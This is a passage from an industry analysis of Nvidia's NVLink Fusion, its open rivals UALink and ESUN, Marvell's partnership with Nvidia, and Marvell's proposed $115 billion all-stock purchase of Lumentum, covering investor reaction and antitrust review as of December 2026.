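On 1 December 2026, Murphy reportedly said that revenue from scale-up optics was effectively zero but could reach an annual rate of $1 billion within a year. The whole category would then reach $1 billion about a year earlier than Marvell had originally planned for Celestial alone. This would require $250 million of sales in a single quarter from products that had barely begun to ship, while fibre assembly, testing and yield still limit production of co-packaged optics. Near-packaged engines avoid some of those problems, so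 they are the more likely route to the target.

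## Who controls the network between the chips

Control of a scale-up network comes from its switches and its protocol, the rules that chips and switches follow to address, send and acknowledge data. Optical engines carry that data without interpreting it, so a company could supply all the optics and still not control the network. Nvidia owns the NVLink protocol, while Marvell sells parts both for NVLink and for networks that compete with it. The partnership could therefore give cloud companies more choice, or it could keep their custom chips dependent on Nvidia.

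### How NVLink Fusion works

In a scale-up network, an accelerator can read and write other accelerators' memory almost as if it were its own. This requires a circuit that turns each request into messages the switches can process. Nvidia builds this circuit into its GPUs. For other companies' chips, NVLink Fusion provides it as a chiplet that shares a package with the XPU. Marvell (2025) gave the chiplet's bandwidth as up to 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions, when it joined the programme. That matches a Blackwell GPU's bandwidth but is half of a Rubin GPU's, so an XPU would need two chiplets, or a faster version, to match Rubin.

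A cloud company can use the programme to connect its own XPUs to NVLink or to pair Nvidia's GPUs with another company's CPUs. Marvell is one of several companies that offer a way into the programme. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung's contract chipmaking business offers design and manufacturing for NVLink-compatible chips, and that Arm lets its licensees build CPUs with NVLink.

Tom's Hardware reports that every NVLink Fusion system must contain at least one Nvidia product, which can be a CPU, a GPU or a switch. This guarantees Nvidia some revenue from each system, but the amount depends on the product the customer chooses. A rack laid out like the NVL72, with XPUs in place of the 72 GPUs, could still contain 36 Nvidia CPUs and 18 NVLink switch chips. Nvidia would lose its most valuable sale but keep control of the network. A rack with Nvidia's CPUs and another company's switches would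 also satisfy the reported rule, but Nvidia would have much less control over the network.

It is unclear whether Nvidia would allow another company's NVLink switches. In the March announcement, Marvell's work includes scale-up networking compatible with NVLink Fusion, which could mean complete switches or only cables, retimers and optical engines. A customer who could buy NVLink switches from several makers would depend far less on Nvidia.

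### The open alternatives

UALink (Ultra Accelerator Link) is the closest open equivalent of NVLink. Like NVLink, it lets accelerators read and write each other's memory. A consortium that includes AMD, Intel and several cloud companies writes the specification. The first version, released in April 2025, supports lanes of 200 gigabits per second and up to 1,024 accelerators. Several companies can make compatible chips and compete for the same customer. UALink's main weakness is that it came late. Nvidia has shipped NVLink switches for years, while Marvell is still developing its UALink switches.

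ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking) instead adapts ordinary Ethernet. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, started it in October 2025. ESUN covers how switches format and forward scale-up traffic, and leaves the accelerator's side of the link to each company. Marvell, Broadcom, AMD and Nvidia take part. Nvidia sells Ethernet switches as well as NVLink, so its membership is a low-risk hedge in case customers choose Ethernet, and is little evidence of its plans for NVLink.

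Nvidia has gone further towards a shared standard in optics. In March 2026 it formed the Optical Compute Interconnect group with AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The group is writing a common specification for the optical part of scale-up links, so that optical engines from different suppliers can work together regardless of the protocol they carry.

| Specification | What it covers | Who controls it | Nvidia's role | Marvell's role |
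|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink Fusion | Protocol, chiplet, switches and rack systems | Nvidia | Owner | Partner for custom XPUs and compatible networking |
| UALink | Protocol between accelerators and switches | A consortium | None | Developing switches |
| ESUN | How Ethernet switches handle scale-up traffic | The Open Compute Project | Participant | Participant, developing switches |
| Optical Compute Interconnect | The optical part of the link | Its member companies | Founding member | Not a founder |

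A common optical specification could help Marvell sell engines for NVLink systems, because customers would no longer have to buy them from Nvidia. But it would not let a UALink switch process NVLink messages. Nvidia can therefore share the optical specification and still control the network.

### The case that Nvidia keeps control

TrendForce sees the Marvell investment as a way for Nvidia to keep customers who are moving away from its GPUs. It argues that even cloud companies that use custom XPUs will build on "NVIDIA-defined interconnect, switching, and optical communication frameworks". For that to happen, cloud companies must keep moving work to custom chips and choose NVLink to connect them, and Nvidia must be able to set the terms afterwards.

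The move to custom chips is well under way. Murphy expects Marvell's custom business "to more than double next year" (Moadel, 2026, *Marvell Falls 6% Despite Raised Outlook as Jefferies Cuts Price Target*).

Nvidia's power to set terms is also fairly clear, since it owns the protocol and decides when to offer a faster chiplet. If Nvidia's GPUs received each new version of NVLink a year before other companies' chips did, XPUs would always have the slower connection. The difference could be large. The speed Marvell cited in 2025 was 1.8 terabytes per second, half of Rubin's 3.6, though Nvidia may have a faster chiplet for partners by now.

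Nothing in the published terms of the investment stops a Marvell customer from choosing UALink or Ethernet over NVLink, although TrendForce writes as if it ensures that custom chips stay on Nvidia's network. Amazon is the best evidence for TrendForce's view, since it said in December 2025 that its future Trainium4 accelerators would support NVLink Fusion, but it is also a member of the UALink consortium. Marvell has not named any customer that will use its custom chips with NVLink.

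TrendForce's reading would be much stronger if a licence barred Marvell's customers from using a rival network in the same chip, or if Marvell dropped its UALink and ESUN switches. A large cloud company moving its accelerators from its own network to NVLink would also support it.

### The case that customers gain choice

Marvell says NVLink Fusion gives customers "greater flexibility and choice", and in one sense it does. Before the programme, a cloud company that wanted NVLink between its accelerators had to buy Nvidia's GPUs. Now it can use NVLink with accelerators it designs itself, and it can still buy the other options Marvell sells.

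Marvell's other products support Murphy's description of the company as the industry's Switzerland, a neutral supplier that can sell to each side. Marvell is investing in switches for two of NVLink's rivals. At least one large cloud company has also chosen Marvell's Photonic Fabric for its own XPUs, although Marvell has not said which protocol those links will carry.

The claim is weaker for customers who have already chosen NVLink. Designing an accelerator normally takes years, and the NVLink chiplet goes inside the package. To change networks, a customer would need a new package, different switches, new communication software and perhaps different racks. Because the connection is in a separate chiplet, the customer could replace it in the next generation without redesigning the whole XPU. The customer would then depend on Nvidia for a generation or two of hardware, long enough to affect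 many billions of dollars of spending.

TrendForce and Marvell are therefore partly describing different stages of chip design. NVLink Fusion gives a company more choice before it has designed its accelerator, but less afterwards. Marvell could show that the choice lasts by selling the same XPU in NVLink and UALink versions, or by selling large numbers of its own switches that compete with Nvidia's. A licence that lets other companies make NVLink switches would be even better evidence.

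Neither company has published the price or duration of an NVLink Fusion licence. It is also unknown whether Nvidia can refuse a particular customer, or whether one package may connect to both NVLink and a rival network. There is no public sign of exclusivity on either side, and Nvidia's shares in Marvell give it little power to make the company favour NVLink.

### Broadcom and Google

Broadcom is the main alternative to both companies. It designs custom accelerators, makes Ethernet switches and has its own co-packaged optics, so it can supply most of a scale-up network without Nvidia parts. Tom's Hardware lists Broadcom among the companies that back UALink instead of NVLink Fusion, but Broadcom's main effort is in Ethernet. BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell to buy Lumentum in US$115 billion deal in AI data-center bet* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Broadcom as the larger rival, with a wider range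 of data-centre hardware.

Broadcom's strength may help explain why Nvidia would invest in Marvell, which helps customers avoid Nvidia's GPUs. A cloud company that designs its accelerator with Broadcom will probably connect it by Ethernet, while one that works with Marvell might choose NVLink. If many customers will build custom chips anyway, Nvidia is better off when they work with Marvell rather than Broadcom. Neither Nvidia nor Marvell has given this as a reason.

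Google shows the limits of that strategy. Broadcom has long been its main partner for custom chips, but in August 2026 Marvell signed an agreement to supply chips that sit alongside Google's AI processors. BNN Bloomberg reports that the agreement could bring Marvell up to $120 billion in sales through fiscal 2033. Google connects its TPU accelerators with its own network, and neither Google nor Marvell has linked the agreement to NVLink.

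The Google agreement is good evidence for Marvell's reading because it gives Marvell a strong reason to stay neutral. The possible sales are $120 billion, 60 times what Nvidia invested, though Marvell will receive the full amount only if it meets every milestone. Revenue and a share purchase are not directly comparable, but Marvell would still risk far more by favouring Nvidia over Google than it could gain from Nvidia's investment alone.

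### What Marvell would get from Lumentum

Marvell's agreement to buy Lumentum, announced on 2 November 2026, would change Marvell's position more than Nvidia's investment did. According to the companies' announcement, Lumentum's stockholders would receive 4.5 Marvell shares for each of their own. The companies valued Lumentum at $115 billion, including debt. Marvell's current stockholders would own about 67 per cent of the combined company and Lumentum's about 33 per cent. Murphy would remain chairman and chief executive, and three Lumentum directors would join Marvell's board of seven.

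Lasers are the main part of the optical link that Marvell does not make. Marvell pays other companies to manufacture the chips it designs, while Lumentum has its own indium phosphide factories. On the call about the deal, Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, called this capacity one of the scarcest and most strategic in the semiconductor industry, according to 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)千亿美元收购电话会* (2026), a Chinese report with a transcript. The report also says that Lumentum's laser production has reportedly sold out until early 2029.

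Marvell argues that one company should design the electronics, the photonic chip and the laser together. The technical reason is sound, since any extra loss in the optics requires more light from the laser, and a designer who controls every part can choose where an improvement is easiest. But companies can also get much of this benefit by cooperating. Nvidia, for example, designed its photonic switches with lasers from outside suppliers, including Lumentum.

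Lumentum would also bring optical circuit switches, which steer light from one fibre to another without converting it to an electrical signal. Marvell and Lumentum had already announced a joint demonstration of these switches for scale-up networks in March 2026, the same month Nvidia invested in both companies.

On the day of the deal, Lumentum announced its second large order for the newer near-packaged and co-packaged optics. Hurlston expected the order to bring in more than $5 billion of revenue. That is many times what Marvell has forecast for its own scale-up optics in fiscal 2028, though Hurlston's figure presumably covers several years.

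### Nvidia's position after the purchase

Nvidia invested $2 billion in both Marvell and Lumentum in March 2026, $2 billion in each, so it would own a small stake in the combined company. Its preferred shares convert to about 2.4 per cent of Marvell, or about 1.6 per cent after the purchase. *Marvell to buy Nvidia-backed Lumentum in a $115bn all-stock deal* (Dina, 2026) reports a gain for the year that implies Lumentum's share price was about $370 at the start of 2026. If Nvidia paid at least that much, it bought no more than about 6 per cent of Lumentum, which would become 2 per cent of the combined company, and its total stake would be under 4 per cent.

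Nvidia's contracts are likely to matter more than its shares. In March, Lumentum promised Nvidia some of its future laser capacity, and such agreements usually survive a takeover. But Marvell would own the factories and decide how to divide any uncommitted output among its own optical engines, Nvidia and other customers. Nvidia would depend on a company that sells optics and switches for rival networks.

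If the purchase goes ahead, Lumentum will come under Marvell's management, and Nvidia will have a weaker hold on the supply of lasers than it seemed to have in March. Nvidia still has Coherent and Sumitomo as alternatives. The purchase complicates TrendForce's description of Nvidia's investments in Lumentum, Coherent and Marvell as parts of one strategy to secure every layer from lasers to system design.

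Other customers have a similar worry. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan asked on the call whether Marvell would start to compete with the module makers that buy its DSPs. He estimated that Marvell has more than 70 per cent of the DSP market and suggested that these customers might turn to other suppliers. *Marvell's Lumentum deal gives optical DSP rivals until 2028* (Liu, 2026) raises the same risk and notes that rivals have a long time to win those customers over before the deal closes.

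Murphy replied that Marvell already sells both its own modules and the chips for competing ones, and that this would not change. Hurlston said that Lumentum supplies lasers to almost all its competitors, and that several module makers had expressed support for the deal. These are fair points, but each company has so far controlled only part of what a module maker needs. The combined company would supply the lasers and most of the DSPs, which would give it more power over the same customers. How it divides lasers during a shortage would be a good test of whether Marvell is neutral.

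### Investors' reaction

When news of the talks came out, Marvell's shares fell 9.3 per cent in late trading on 28 October and Lumentum's rose 13 per cent, according to Morningstar's *Marvell Shares Fall on Report of Talks to Acquire Lumentum* (2026). By the close on 2 November, Marvell was down by nearly a third. Lumentum had lost its early gain and fell 18.6 per cent that day alone.

The number of Marvell shares in the offer is fixed, so the offer loses value whenever Marvell's share price falls.

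| Date | Marvell share price | Value of 4.5 Marvell shares |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October, close | $251.65 | $1,132 |
| 2 November, close | $171.41 | $771 |
| 2 December, morning | $143.90 | $648 |

The companies advertised a premium of 23.9 per cent over Lumentum's price on 28 October, which was about $914. By the close of the day they announced the deal, the offer was already worth less than that. Lumentum's shares closed at $684.40, about 11 per cent below the value of the offer. Such a gap is normal when investors face a long wait and are not sure the deal will close. Marvell's later fall may have other causes too, and on 2 December its shares were still up 70 per cent for the year.

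Analysts objected mainly to the price and the timing. On the call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America said the price was about equal to the entire market Lumentum expects to address in 2030, while Marvell was worth less than half of its market. Arya also asked how Marvell could know it was not buying at the peak of a shortage. 金融界 reports that Axel Rudolph, an analyst at the trading firm IG, called the purchase a huge gamble.

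Since Marvell is paying in shares, whether the price is fair depends on what each company contributes. Lumentum earned $461 million in adjusted profit in its latest quarter, and Marvell earned roughly $1 billion. Lumentum would therefore contribute about 31 per cent of current profit, and its stockholders would receive 33 per cent of the combined company. The terms look more generous to Lumentum's stockholders on Marvell's forecasts for fiscal 2031, which give Marvell $79 billion of revenue and Lumentum $25 billion before any benefit from merging, according to EconoTimes' *Marvell Projects $115 Billion Combined Revenue by Fiscal 2031 With Lumentum Deal* (2026). Lumentum would then contribute only 24 per cent of revenue.

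The difference has to come from the merger. Marvell estimates that the combined company could gain another $11 billion of revenue by winning more of its market, but says in its merger filing that this figure is not public guidance or a target. It also expects to save more than $1 billion a year, mainly in production costs. In December, Arya called the targets connected with Lumentum "too aggressive", according to Moadel. Jefferies cut its price target for Marvell from $450 to $250 but continued to recommend the shares.

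Murphy denied that the shortage was the reason for acting now. He said the shift to optics in scale-up networks had already arrived, and compared the purchase to Marvell's acquisition of Inphi, which also looked expensive at the time but has since grown its business more than tenfold. Inphi is a fair precedent for Marvell's ability to develop an optical business, but it is weaker evidence about the timing. A month later, Murphy reportedly said Marvell had effectively no revenue from scale-up optics, so even if customers have settled on optics, most of their spending is still to come.

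### Antitrust review and closing date

Stockholders of both companies and regulators in several countries still have to approve the purchase. Optics & Photonics News' *Marvell Makes US$115 Billion Bet on Lumentum and AI Optics* (2026) suggests that antitrust review, possibly including scrutiny in China, could determine whether the deal goes ahead and on what terms.

Regulators have two obvious concerns. Both companies sell optical modules, so the purchase would remove a competitor in some products. The combined company would also make lasers and DSPs, which rival module makers need, and could charge those rivals more or supply them last. A regulator could approve the deal on condition that Marvell keeps supplying rivals on fair terms. China has a direct interest in such a condition because several of the largest module makers are Chinese.

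Marvell accepted a substantial part of the risk that the purchase fails. It must pay Lumentum $3.2 billion if regulators block the deal, or $5.8 billion if Marvell's board withdraws support. Lumentum would owe Marvell $2.9 billion if its own board withdrew support. The $3.2 billion payment would be larger than Nvidia's investment in Marvell.

Marvell and Lumentum originally expected to close their deal in the first half of 2028. By early December 2026, Marvell was aiming for the end of 2027, as Moadel and EconoTimes report, but regulators have no obligation to meet that date. Even if they do, the two companies will have to operate separately through 2027, when Murphy expects customers to begin large optical deployments. The first generation of these systems will therefore use parts that the two companies designed separately.

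### Results by December 2026

Eight months after the announcement, Nvidia and Marvell had not named a photonic product, a customer or a delivery date for their joint work, or shown a prototype. Murphy's brief remarks on the May earnings call are still the most specific public description of progress.

Several related developments cannot be attributed to the collaboration. Nvidia developed its photonic switches, which are already in use, before the partnership. An unnamed cloud company chose Celestial's technology for its XPUs, but Marvell has not connected that choice with Nvidia. Murphy expects optical deployments from 2027, but he was referring to Marvell's customers in general. Amazon's plan for Trainium4 concerns NVLink Fusion, and Amazon announced it before the photonics partnership began.

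The lack of results does not mean the work has failed. Complex chips usually take two years or more to go from design to volume production, and Nvidia's first large optical NVLink systems are not due until 2028. A joint product for those systems could easily still be secret in December 2026. But the public record is equally consistent with a much smaller project, such as Marvell adapting its drivers and amplifiers for Nvidia's next optical engines.
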